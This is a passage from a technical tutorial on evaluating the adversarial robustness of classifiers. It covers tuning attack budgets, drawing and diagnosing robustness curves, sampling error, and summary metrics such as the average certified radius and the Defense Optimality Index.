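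Varying the budget during training adds candidates instead of choosing among them. In the adaptive version, Kinfu and Vidal drew each budget at random from seven values between 0 and 12, and every ten epochs they gave more probability to the budgets with higher losses. This version and one with a rising budget both beat all the fixed budgets at test budgets of 8, 12 and 15, but lost some clean accuracy. Raising the budget during training gave 29.2% accuracy at a test budget of 8, while lowering it gave 11.5%, perhaps because the network lost its robustness during the last, nearly unattacked epochs. Gowal and colleagues also raised the budget gradually from zero, and without this schedule their networks failed to learn on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. The evaluator still has to choose between a varied and a fixed budget on the validation data, using one of the four rules.

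#### When caution backfires

It isn't always cautious to assume a stronger attacker. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, studied people who change their own features to get a favourable decision, such as approval for a loan. They do so only if the gain exceeds the cost, so the gain works like a budget and the cost function like a distance. Unlike spammers, some of these people deserve the decision they want.

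Suppose applicants qualify with a true score of at least 5, and the bank sets its threshold at 8 because it believes they can raise their scores by 3. If they can raise them by only 1, the bank turns down a qualified applicant with a true score of 6, who can reach only 7. Accuracy in this setting can be lower at a smaller budget, so the guarantee from tuning at the largest budget doesn't hold.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld calculate the loss for two equally common classes whose scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. Let $m$ be the distance from the centre of each class to the best boundary and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. If the designer misjudges how far people can move their scores by $e$, the error rate rises by

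$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right) - \frac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-e}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{m+e}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If the centres are two standard deviations from the boundary, a mistake of half a standard deviation adds 1.4 percentage points to the error rate. A mistake of one standard deviation adds 5.7 points, and a mistake of two adds 22.7. The formula gives the same result for overestimates and underestimates.

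They also prove that for any two cost functions that weight the features differently, there is a distribution of people on which a classifier that is perfect under one cost function does no better than chance under the other. This rules out a general guarantee, but they constructed the distribution to be as bad as possible, so the theorem doesn't predict what will happen on real data.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld list the plausible costs and choose the classifier whose highest loss over the list is lowest. For a fixed linear classifier, the cost affects the loss only by setting the furthest that anyone can move their score, so a computer can find the worst cost quickly. They advise making the set wide enough to contain the true cost but no wider than necessary. The same advice applies to a range of budgets, because one implausibly large value can determine which classifier is chosen.

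### Mistakes in tuning

#### Joining the best results into one curve

An evaluator who tunes separately for each test budget and joins the best results draws a curve that no single classifier achieves. The three fixed-budget video networks would give her a curve of 70.1%, 40.5%, 23.3%, 13.6% and 12.1%, where the first figure is clean accuracy and the last is accuracy at a budget of 15. The network that reaches 12.1% at a budget of 15 has a clean accuracy of only 34.3%.

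Gowal and colleagues drew such joined curves in bold and the individual networks as faded lines. Miller and colleagues similarly plotted the best result over all classifiers at each success rate, next to the curve for one standard classifier. A joined curve is useful as an upper limit because it shows what a designer who knew the budget in advance could achieve. It is also the benchmark in the regret calculation. It should never appear as the robustness curve of a deployable classifier.

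#### Tuning only the new method

If an evaluator tunes a new method carefully but runs the older one with its usual settings, she can't tell how much of the gain comes from the method. Wang and Zhang compared their method with standard adversarial training, which used a training budget of 8. Under the 200-step attack, the older method scored 48.1% and their best version 60.3%, a gain of 12.2 percentage points. With the same training budget and a shorter training schedule, their method scored 51.7%, so only 3.6 points came from the method itself. Longer training added another 1.9 points, and reducing the training budget from 8 to 4 added 6.7. The older method might also have gained from a smaller training budget, but the comparison didn't include that test.

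Robust overfitting causes the same problem when the new method stops early and the older one runs to the end. Every method should get the same search over training budgets and stopping times, with about the same number of candidates.

#### Tuning against a weak attack

A weak attack misleads an evaluator more in tuning than in a single measurement, because the evaluator compares many candidates and keeps the one that resists the attack best, which may be the one with the most misleading gradients. Wang and Zhang trained six networks with different one-step attacks. One classified 99.1% of the images correctly under a one-step attack, although its clean accuracy was only 55.2%, because it had learned to infer the correct label from the pattern of the attack. Under a seven-step attack, its accuracy was zero. An evaluator who tuned with the one-step attack would have chosen this network over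 one that scored 62.6% with one step and 46.8% with seven.

Robust accuracy above clean accuracy is an obvious warning sign, but most problems are harder to spot. The evaluator should apply the checks from the previous section to the leading candidates before making her final choice, not only to the winner on the test data.

#### Choosing settings on the test data

The highest of several noisy results is usually too high. Suppose five classifiers each have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator measures each on its own sample of 1,000 test inputs. Each result has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the highest of the five is on average about 1.8 points too high. If all five are tested on the same inputs, their errors are partly shared and the bias is smaller. The same bias arises if the evaluator tries several tuning budgets and reports the one with the best test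 curve.

In the MNIST comparison, Gowal and colleagues reported the training budget that gave the lowest error for each test budget. With 10,000 test images and at most twelve networks per method, this selection probably lowered the errors by no more than a few tenths of a percentage point. With 200 candidates and a few hundred test inputs, the effect could be larger than the difference between two methods.

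The evaluator may strengthen the attack after opening the test data, because this only makes the estimate for the frozen classifier more accurate. But if she changes the classifier in response, she needs new test data.

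## Running the test over a range of budgets

Once the classifier's settings are final, the evaluator attacks the test data at a series of budgets and keeps the rest of the threat model the same.

### What each part of the curve shows

At a budget of zero there is no attack, so the test measures clean accuracy. Comparing this with the clean accuracy of the same method without a defence shows how much the defence lowers it. In Kinfu and Vidal's video experiment, training at a budget of 8 lowered clean accuracy from 92.3% to 64.1%. A sweep that starts at the smallest positive budget leaves out this loss, which matters most where attacks are rare. The sweep function in SecML, a Python library for testing the security of machine learning, repeats an attack at increasing budgets and adds zero to the start of the list if the user has left it out.

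The part of the curve below the tuning budget shows how much accuracy recovers when the attacker is weaker than expected. The video network trained at a budget of 8 classified 23.3% of the videos correctly at a test budget of 8 and 39.9% at 4. The network trained at 4 scored 40.5% at a test budget of 4, so training at the higher budget lowered accuracy against the weaker attacker by only 0.6 percentage points.

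Above the tuning budget, the curve shows how fast the protection fails. The same network's accuracy fell to 13.6% at a budget of 12 and 10.6% at 15. The tuning budget is usually a guess, so if accuracy falls steeply just above it, slightly underestimating the attacker's budget would mean a large loss of accuracy.

### Choosing the grid

The grid of budgets should always include zero and the tuning budget, and the graph should mark the tuning budget so that readers can see which results are below it and which are above. If the budget counts words, the evaluator can test every whole number. If it is a distance, she might start with a quarter, half, one, one and a half, two and four times the tuning budget. She can then attack about 200 validation inputs and add a budget between any two neighbouring ones where accuracy falls by more than ten points. She should fix the grid before she sees any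 test results, so that she can't end it just before accuracy collapses.

The range should end where accuracy approaches zero or the original labels stop being valid, whichever comes first. If the labels become invalid first, the evaluator stops there and reports the remaining accuracy. Most of the tested budgets should be ones at which the classifier is still useful. Šircelj and Skočaj, in *Accuracy-perturbation Curves for Evaluation of Adversarial Attack and Defence Methods*, criticize earlier work for considering only attacks that cause errors 100% of the time, although a 50% error rate is already a problem in practice.

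### One grid for every classifier

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used a common grid to compare neural networks with kernel machines. A kernel machine measures how similar an input is to each training example and adds up these similarities, each multiplied by a learned weight. With the Laplacian kernel, similarity falls exponentially with distance.

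They tested the classifiers on three datasets of small greyscale images, each with ten classes: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). The $\ell_\infty$ budgets, in units of 1/255, were 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 20, 32, 40 and 55. The table gives accuracy under PGD on FashionMNIST for four classifiers without adversarial training. WideResNet is a much larger network than LeNet, and the two kernel machines differ in their training loss.

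| Budget (out of 255) | WideResNet (%) | LeNet | Kernel SVM | Kernel logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.57 | 90.54 | 90.01 | 88.18 |
| 1 | 77.60 | 84.04 | 88.39 | 86.64 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 26.88 | 69.11 | 73.03 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 34.76 | 48.19 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12.67 | 33.83 |
| 55 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 26.00 |

By a budget of 8, the four classifiers' accuracy ranking is the reverse of their ranking at a budget of zero. A grid that ended at 8 would have covered WideResNet's whole decline, but even a budget of 55 is too small to show where kernel logistic regression's accuracy reaches zero. The data set matters as much as the classifier. At a budget of 6, WideResNet correctly classified 0.80% of FashionMNIST images and 98.70% of QMNIST images.

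Yadav and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, with training budgets of 8 for FashionMNIST, 16 for KMNIST and 24 for QMNIST. On KMNIST at a test budget of 40, two and a half times the training budget, the adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0% accuracy, while kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% without adversarial training. The exact figures need checking, because the accuracy of a Gaussian SVM is 16.2% in the same passage but 3.89% in an appendix table. The list of test budgets also omits 16 and 24, although the captions describe a highlighted row for the training budget, so readers can't see how the KMNIST and QMNIST networks perform at the budgets they were trained for.

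Yadav and colleagues chose settings for nearly every classifier by clean validation accuracy, which means the tuning budget was zero. Every attacked point on these curves is therefore above the tuning budget. Tuning on attacked data might have raised the curves. With the Laplacian kernel, for example, making similarity fall off faster with distance often lowered clean accuracy but improved accuracy under strong attacks.

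### A separate range for each classifier

Testing every classifier on the same grid of budgets makes the results comparable, but for a particular classifier, most of those budgets may be so small that attacks almost never succeed or so large that they almost always do. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, instead chose budgets for each adversarially trained network so that the attack success rate was neither negligible nor total.

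Their $\ell_1$ budget limits the total change to an image. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 4 is enough to switch four of the image's 3,072 colour values from one extreme to the other. At this budget, an attack fooled an ordinary network, ResNet-18, on 96.04% of the images it had classified correctly. The same attack fooled a network trained against $\ell_1$ attacks on only 8.65%, so they also tested that network at 12. They tested a robust ImageNet network at 20 and 255. They compare results at the larger budgets only within each network, since a success rate at 12 on one network isn't comparable with a success rate at 255 on another.

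These success rates leave out the images that the network got wrong before the attack. If $s(b)$ is the success rate at budget $b$, robust accuracy is

$$A(b) = A(0)\,\big(1 - s(b)\big).$$

Shirian and colleagues never test a budget of zero, but they report how many images each network classified correctly without an attack. The $\ell_1$-trained network got 8,706 of 10,000 right, so $A(0)$ is 87.1% and $A(4)$ is $0.8706 \times 0.9135$, or 79.5%. The same calculation gives 95.0% and 3.8% for ResNet-18.

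Shirian and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether $\ell_1$ attacks depend on large changes to a few colour values. They capped the change to any single value and looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success. They did this at two total budgets for 18 combinations of an ordinary network and an attack. At the larger budget, the tightest cap was lower in ten cases and the same in the other eight. For one attack on an ImageNet network, doubling the total budget from 10 to 20 lowered the cap from 16/255 to 4/255.

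They suggest that a larger budget gives the attacker more room to spread the change out. Near-total success may also contribute, because an attacker who needs only half the budget for an image can make a less efficient change and still succeed. The rule against near-total success applied only to the adversarially trained networks, and attacks on the ordinary CIFAR networks succeeded between 89% and 98% of the time at the larger budget. A third budget, small enough for about half of the attacks to fail, would help separate the two explanations.

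### Two ways to obtain the curve

The direct method is to run a fresh attack at every budget. The evaluator can save time by starting with the smallest budget and dropping each input once an attack succeeds on it, because the same change is still allowed at every larger budget. She has to keep the altered inputs to do this. SecML can store them for each budget, but doesn't by default.

Alternatively, she can run one minimum-norm attack on each input and record $d_i$, the size of the smallest successful change it finds. She then gets the whole curve by counting:

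$$A(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[d_i > b].$$

The inequality is strict because an attacker whose budget equals $d_i$ can just afford the change. Suppose five images have distances of 0, 2, 5, 5 and 11, where the first was misclassified before any attack:

| Budget | Images with $d_i > b$ | $A(b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.2 |
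| 11 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out the misclassified image would make the curve wrongly start at 1. If the attack never succeeds on an image, the evaluator should record that image's distance as infinite and count the image as correct at every budget.

If the search stops too early on one of the images with a distance of 5 and returns 9, measured accuracy is 0.4 instead of 0.2 at budgets from 5 up to 9 and is unchanged at other budgets. Each overestimated distance raises the curve only between the true distance and the reported one.

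An evaluator who has only a fixed-budget attack can estimate distances by bisection, as Yadav and colleagues did. She attacks with the budget in the middle of the range, continues in the lower half if the attack succeeds and in the upper half if it fails, and repeats. If the range is 0 to 64, six attacks locate the distance to within 1. On 423 test images from KMNIST, Yadav and colleagues found that, for the median image, fooling kernel logistic regression took a change nearly twice as large as fooling the adversarially trained networks.

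Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks can be about equally strong. Shirian and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images at an $\ell_1$ budget of 4. A minimum-norm attack called FMN succeeded on 95.7% and a fixed-budget version of PGD on 96.2%, while the full AutoAttack collection reached 98.5%. FMN had the advantage of needing only one run to produce results for both of the study's budgets.

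A sensible compromise is to draw the whole curve with a minimum-norm attack, then run several fixed-budget attacks at the tuning budget and a few other budgets. If one of these attacks finds a successful change smaller than the recorded $d_i$, the evaluator replaces $d_i$ with the new size.

Some attacks have settings that control the size of the change only indirectly. For these, she can follow Šircelj and Skočaj, who run attacks with many settings, plot accuracy against the size of the change, and take the lower edge of the points as the worst case.

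### Diagnosing faults from the shape

#### A curve that rises

True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, so if measured accuracy rises, the attack normally missed successful perturbations at the larger budget. Sampling error can't explain the rise if the evaluator uses the same inputs at every budget. Before attributing the rise to the attack, she should check that the classifier makes no random choices and that the budget is an upper limit, not an exact amount.

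Shirian and colleagues found that an attack succeeded less often when they removed its cap on changes to single colour values. With a cap of 32/255, the attack fooled the image network ViT-B/16 on 78.75% of 800 images. Without the cap, it fooled the network on only 63.50%, although every change allowed under the cap was still allowed. The uncapped search therefore failed on at least 122 images where the capped search had succeeded. On another network, the uncapped success rate was 4 percentage points below the capped rate after one run and 2 points below after five, so too little searching explains at least part of the gap.

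The evaluator can repair such a curve by counting an input as an error at every budget above the one where an attack first succeeded. This removes the rise, but the attack may still be weak at all budgets. A minimum-norm curve can never rise, so a weak attack can't be detected this way. Running independent fixed-budget attacks on a sample of inputs is therefore useful even if the final curve is computed from minimum-norm distances.

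#### A curve that stays above zero

A curve can level off above zero for a good reason, as the five-word spam filter's does at 0.5 because nobody alters the legitimate emails. For images, the evaluator can test the attack by letting it change every pixel by up to half of the full scale, which is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier has to give that grey image one label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can't exceed 10%. If the measured accuracy at this budget is higher, the attack has failed. The evaluator should leave this point out of the reported curve, since a grey rectangle has no correct label.

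Yadav and colleagues show that a high curve can be misleading. One of their classifiers approximates a Laplacian kernel machine with 50,000 random features. On KMNIST, its accuracy under PGD fell only from 89.43% without an attack to 84.62% at a budget of 8 and 59.37% at 55. Under SPSA, an attack that nudges all the pixels at random and estimates the gradient from the change in the loss, its accuracy was 30.12% at 8 and 8.04% at 55. The classifier masked its gradients, and Yadav and colleagues warn readers not to take the PGD results at face value.

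The SPSA curve also flattens, with accuracy falling only from 8.55% at a budget of 20 to 8.04% at 55. This may be the classifier's true accuracy under attack, since up to a tenth of the altered images will be correct by accident if it gives nearly all of them the same label. But the SPSA search may also have stopped improving before it found alterations that would lower accuracy further.

Kernel logistic regression kept 26.00% accuracy on FashionMNIST at a budget of 55, which is harder to judge. SPSA was less effective than PGD, leaving 30.38%, so it gave no sign of gradient masking. However, both attacks follow the slope of the same loss and could fail together. Running them at a budget of half the full scale would at least show whether they can push accuracy below 10%.

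A plateau can also come from the attack's settings. If the attack starts at the original image, ten steps of size 2 can't move a pixel by more than 20, so raising the budget above 20 doesn't change the result and the curve goes flat. Yadav and colleagues avoided this by making each step a tenth of the budget and taking 100 steps.

#### A sudden drop

A steep fall in accuracy is often real, because many inputs may need changes of about the same size to be misclassified. On QMNIST, WideResNet's accuracy fell from 75.85% at a budget of 20 to 1.68% at 32, and LeNet's fell from 79.66% to 35.52%. The wide gap between these budgets may make the falls look more abrupt than they are, and extra points at 23, 26 and 29 would show their shape. A classifier that rounds pixel values can also have a real drop, because small changes have no effect until they cross a rounding boundary. A classifier that labels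 linked items jointly, as in Torkamani's experiments, can have one too, because a few errors spread to neighbours.

The evaluator should be more suspicious if the drop comes exactly where she changed the attack's settings, for example by adding steps at larger budgets. The attack may have been failing before that point, which would make the earlier part of the curve too high. She can test this with little compute by shrinking the changes that succeeded just above the drop to fit the budget just below it, then trying them again. If many still fool the classifier, the attack at the smaller budget had missed them.

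A large drop in accuracy just above a budget of zero suggests a programming error, such as scaling the images differently in the clean test and the attack. The kernel-machine study's budget of 0.1 is useful for catching this. At that budget, LeNet's accuracy on FashionMNIST fell only from 90.54% to 90.03%, as expected for such a tiny change.

### Sampling error

Even with a perfect attack, the curve depends on which inputs happened to be in the test set. If $p$ is the measured robust accuracy on $n$ independent inputs, the usual 95% interval is

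$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 inputs, the 95% confidence interval from the normal approximation is about ±3.1 percentage points at 50% accuracy and ±1.9 points at 90%. Halving the interval takes four times as many inputs. The approximation is unreliable near zero. If the classifier gets none of the 1,000 inputs right, the interval has zero width. The Wilson interval, which Shirian and colleagues use for their success rates, runs from 0% to about 0.4% in that case.

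These intervals reflect only sampling error, the variation that comes from which images happen to be in the test set. A weak attack makes the estimate too high, and a larger test set doesn't correct that. Repeating the attack with different random seeds doesn't measure sampling error. Yadav and colleagues found that their results barely changed between seeds, which shows that the attack is consistent on those images but not how much the results would vary with other images.

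The points on one curve are not independent because they come from the same inputs. An input that survives a budget of 5 has also survived a budget of 4. Let $p$ be the accuracy at the smaller budget and $p'$ the accuracy at the larger one. The chance that an input survives both is simply $p'$, so the covariance of the two measured accuracies is $(p' - pp')/n = p'(1-p)/n$, and their correlation is

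$$\sqrt{\frac{p'(1-p)}{p(1-p')}}.$$

For accuracies of 50% and 48%, this is 0.96. If the test set happens to contain many easy inputs, both points will be too high, and so will most of the curve. Ten points above a target are therefore much weaker evidence than ten separate experiments above it.

Because the same inputs are tested at every budget, the difference in accuracy between two budgets can be estimated more precisely than if the points were independent. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 inputs falls from 50% at a budget of 4 to 48% at 5. The two intervals overlap for about two thirds of their width, and assuming independence would give the difference an interval of ±4.4 points. But the difference is the share of inputs whose smallest successful perturbation lies between the two budgets, here 20 in 1,000, so its interval is only about ±0.9 points. An evaluator who prefers to resample the data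 should draw inputs, keeping each one's results at all budgets together.

A 95% interval at each budget doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the whole curve lies within all of them. For that she needs a wider band. Since $A(b)$ is the share of distances above $b$, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result about such shares, gives one that covers every budget at once:

$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

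With 1,000 inputs, the margin of error is ±4.3 points, however many budgets the grid contains. This margin assumes that the inputs are independent, so it doesn't apply to linked items such as Torkamani's blogs. For linked items, the evaluator has to repeat the sweep on several separate networks and measure how much the curves differ.

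## Comparing classifiers whose accuracy falls at different rates

If one classifier's robustness curve is at least as high as the others at every budget, an evaluator can recommend that classifier without knowing the attacker's budget. If the curves cross, the best choice depends on that budget.

Suppose three spam filters are tested on the same ten spam messages, and an exhaustive search finds the fewest word changes needed to get each message past each filter. A zero means the filter misses the message even without an attack. The last five columns give the share of messages caught at each budget.

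| Filter | Fewest changes, messages 1 to 10 | 0 (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 30 |

We assume that none of the filters blocks legitimate mail. Without this assumption, the table would be misleading, because a filter that blocked all mail would score 100% in every column.

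If these were validation results, someone tuning at a budget of 0 would choose filter A, at a budget of 1 filter B, and at a budget of 3 filter C. B and C tie at a budget of 2.

### How often curves cross

Crossings also occur between real classifiers. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, which tested 16 classifiers with 15 attacks, two adversarially trained networks changed places twice on CIFAR-10. Standard adversarial training had the higher clean accuracy, at 87.3% compared with 84.9% for a variant called TRADES. TRADES was ahead at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the standard method led again at 0.15. The second crossing is less certain than the first, because the attacks used the same number of steps at every budget, and larger budgets generally need more.

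Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found a complete reversal within the range of budgets that CIFAR-10 papers normally use. They ran PGD on small networks trained with four defences. Converted from error rates to accuracy, their results are:

| Defence | 1/255 (%) | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
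| Margin penalty with adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Certificate-based training | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Margin penalty for several norms | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Adversarial training is best at 1/255 and worst at 8/255, although its gap to the last row at 8/255 is only one percentage point.

They also proved that crossings can follow any pattern. Given any two finite sets of positive budgets with none in common, one can construct a data distribution and two classifiers so that the first classifier is more accurate at every budget in one set and the second at every budget in the other. The construction places the test inputs so that the classifiers lose accuracy in turn. As the budget grows, the first has 1 error, then the second has 2, then the first has 3, then the second has 4, and so on. Results at a few budgets therefore can't guarantee which classifier is better at the budgets between them,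 but the theorem doesn't show that real curves often behave this way.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed replacing "point-wise" measures with whole curves. Even so, Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results at a single budget.

### Averages, areas and weights

An evaluator who wants one number per classifier could average its accuracy over a range of budgets. Over budgets 0 to 2, filter B has the highest mean, at 83.3%, compared with 73.3% for C and 63.3% for A. Over budgets 0 to 4, C has the highest, at 60%, compared with 54% for B and 40% for A. The top filter changes only because the range does, since the filters and messages are the same in both cases.

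Weights have the same effect. Suppose the evaluator believes that 70% of spam arrives unaltered, 20% has one changed word and 10% has two. The weighted accuracies are then 85% for A, 88% for B and 77% for C. If 90% arrives unaltered and 10% has one changed word, A is best, with 96% against 90% and 79%. If a share $p$ of the spam has one changed word and the rest is unaltered, A catches $100 - 40p$ percent and B always catches 90%, so B is better once $p$ exceeds a quarter. This threshold is often more useful than the average, because the evaluator may be confident that $p$ is below a quarter without knowing its value.

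A plain average over an uneven grid also gives unintended extra weight to the parts of the range where more budgets were tested. In the kernel-machine study, six of the twelve budgets were no larger than 6, so a plain average would give half the weight to the lowest ninth of the range. The area under the curve avoids this because it weights each result in proportion to the width of the interval around it.

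The area has a simple interpretation. Input $i$ stays correct until the budget reaches its smallest successful change $d_i$, so it adds $d_i$ to the total, or $E$ if the range ends first at $E$. Therefore

$$\int_0^E A(b)\,db = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(d_i, E).$$

If the range is long enough, the area is the average number of changes the attacker needs, which is 2.0 for filter A, 2.7 for B and 3.0 for C. Dividing these numbers by 5, the number of budgets from 0 to 4, gives the averages of 40%, 54% and 60% above.

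A few very robust inputs can therefore dominate the area. Suppose the last message needed 24 changes to get past filter A instead of 4. A's average would rise to 4.0, the highest of the three, although it would catch no more spam than before at budgets from 0 to 3. If the range ended at a budget of 4, A's mean accuracy would rise only from 40% to 42%.

Like the grid of test budgets, the range should end where labels stop being valid. Risse and colleagues estimate this limit roughly from the distance between the closest pair of inputs from different classes. In CIFAR-10, this $\ell_\infty$ distance is 0.27. Any classifier has to trade accuracy for robustness once the budget reaches half this distance, which is lower than the threshold of about 0.25 that they give. At a budget of 0.135, the attacker can turn both images into the same one halfway between them, and a classifier can give that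 image only one label. For a set of German traffic signs, the smallest distance is 0.07, so the trade-off begins at about 9/255. Only the closest pair is affected at first, so budgets slightly above this limit can still be informative.

### Thresholds

The evaluator can also fix an accuracy and find the largest budget at which each classifier still reaches it. This suits an owner who would switch the filter off if it caught less than a certain share of spam. If the owner needs 80%, filter B is best because it reaches that level with a budget of 1, while A and C do so only without an attack. If 50% is enough, C is best because it reaches that level up to a budget of 3, compared with 2 for B and 1 for A. The owner then has to choose an accuracy instead of a budget, which may be easier.

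The median smallest change is a summary of this kind, because it is the budget at which accuracy falls to about 50%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* lists it in a table next to accuracy at 8/255, and the two measures sometimes rank classifiers differently. Under an iterated gradient attack, one network, which adds random noise to its layers and averages several predictions, had a median of 0.018, while another, trained with certificates, had a median of 0.016. At 8/255, or about 0.031, the noisy network was the less accurate of the two, with 23.5% accuracy compared with 34.3%. A reversal like this shows that the accuracy curves cross, even without a plot of them.

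### The average certified radius

Research on randomised smoothing shows what can happen when a whole field relies on an area. Randomised smoothing is a certificate method that adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a vote on their labels. If $p$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, no change with an $\ell_2$ size below

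$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result of the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. $R$ is the certified radius. Its average over the test inputs, with misclassified inputs counted as zero, is the area under the curve of certified accuracy.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using this average. Their simplest objection is that a classifier that gives every input the same label can have an arbitrarily large average. Noise never changes its answer, so $p = 1$ and the true radius is infinite for every input in that class. An evaluator who estimates $p$ from $N$ noisy copies of each input gets a finite radius, but it grows without limit as $N$ increases.

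The order of two classifiers can also depend on $N$. Sun and colleagues compare this trivial classifier with one that has $p = 0.9$ on every input, using two equally common classes and $\sigma = 1$:

| Noisy copies per input | Average radius, trivial classifier | Average radius, $p = 0.9$ everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Above 200 copies, the trivial classifier always has the larger average, although it gets half the inputs wrong. $N$ is called the "certification budget", but it measures computation, not perturbation.

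Their other main objection is that easy inputs count for too much. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius by about $0.76\sigma$, roughly as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.78. An improvement below 0.50 adds nothing. Sun and colleagues tested whether this could distort training. They took the basic method, which trains on noisy images, and changed it to discard hard images partway through, repeat easy ones more often and look for harmful noise. With $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, the results were:

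| Training | Average radius | Certified accuracy at 0 (%) | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| Modified to favour easy images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, the modified method had a higher average radius than all the published methods, but lower accuracy than the basic method at small radii. The published methods similarly had higher average radii than the basic method but lower accuracy at small radii. Sun and colleagues also reviewed ten papers that claimed a new best result with a customised network, and judged that seven of the claims relied on the average radius alone, without an improvement at every radius.

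The newer methods are better only against strong attackers, so it is a mistake to call them better without that qualification. Sun and colleagues accept that accuracy at large radii has improved, and someone who expects large changes would choose the second row of the table.

They recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, using the best noise level for each. This gives a joined curve, which has the limits described in the section on tuning. They also recommend reporting the distribution of $p$ over the test inputs. If one classifier has a larger share of inputs than another above every value of $p$ from 0.5 to 1, it is better for any number of noisy copies.

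### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues also use the area, but they measure it with attacks and compare each classifier with the best results in a pool. They tested 30 published defences, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images from each data set, and made a separate ranking for each of four norms.

They first built collections of attacks from seven minimum-norm methods, with random restarts and versions aimed at particular wrong classes. They used a greedy procedure that repeatedly added queries to whichever attack lowered the measured curves most per extra query, and stopped it at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger collection contains the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue if necessary. They chose the collections on 17 defences and checked them on the other 13.

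With 12,000 queries, the collection estimated the whole curve at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 of these defences under $\ell_1$, 12 under $\ell_2$ and 10 under $\ell_\infty$. AutoAttack was at some disadvantage because its curve came from results at only ten budgets, joined by straight lines. At the benchmark's own $\ell_\infty$ budget, the collection matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13, though the average difference was 0.2 percentage points. All the attacks in the collection use gradients, so it can't reliably test a defence that masks them.

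To compare defences, let $d_i(f)$ be the value of $d_i$ that the attacks find on classifier $f$. For each image, Scionis and colleagues take the largest of these values over all the classifiers in the pool. The curve for these largest values is the defence frontier, which describes an imaginary classifier as robust on each image as the best real one. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under a classifier's curve divided by the area under the frontier. Because an area is an average distance, this is the same as

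$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\sum_i d_i(f)}{\sum_i \max_{g} d_i(g)},$$

where $g$ ranges over the pool. For the three spam filters, the largest values for the ten messages are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, with an average of 3.4. Filter A therefore has an index of 2.0/3.4, or 59%, B has 79% and C has 88%.

A classifier's index depends on which classifiers are in the pool. If we add a filter that needs six changes on every message, the indices of A, B and C fall to 33%, 45% and 50%. But their order stays the same because we divide every classifier's area by the same number. An evaluator can't compare index values from different pools, but she can rely on the order of two classifiers more than with regret, where adding a candidate can reverse a choice.

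The index gives equal weight to all budgets from zero up to the point where the frontier reaches zero, which depends on the most robust images in the pool. Scionis and colleagues present it as a ranking that doesn't require choosing a budget, but it still involves a choice about how to weight budgets. For the spam filters, it necessarily agrees with the average over budgets 0 to 4 and selects C, even if no spammer ever changes more than one word. The index would fail for a classifier that always gives the same answer, because that classifier's frontier would never reach zero.

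Their results do show that a defence's rank can change with the budget. When they ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under $\ell_2$, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two under $\ell_\infty$. The paper's introduction describes these as shifts beyond the benchmark's usual budget, but the counts in the results section cover the whole tested range, including smaller budgets. Under $\ell_\infty$, only one pair of defences swapped order above the usual budget, so most of the movement under that norm probably came from smaller budgets, where clean accuracy matters more.

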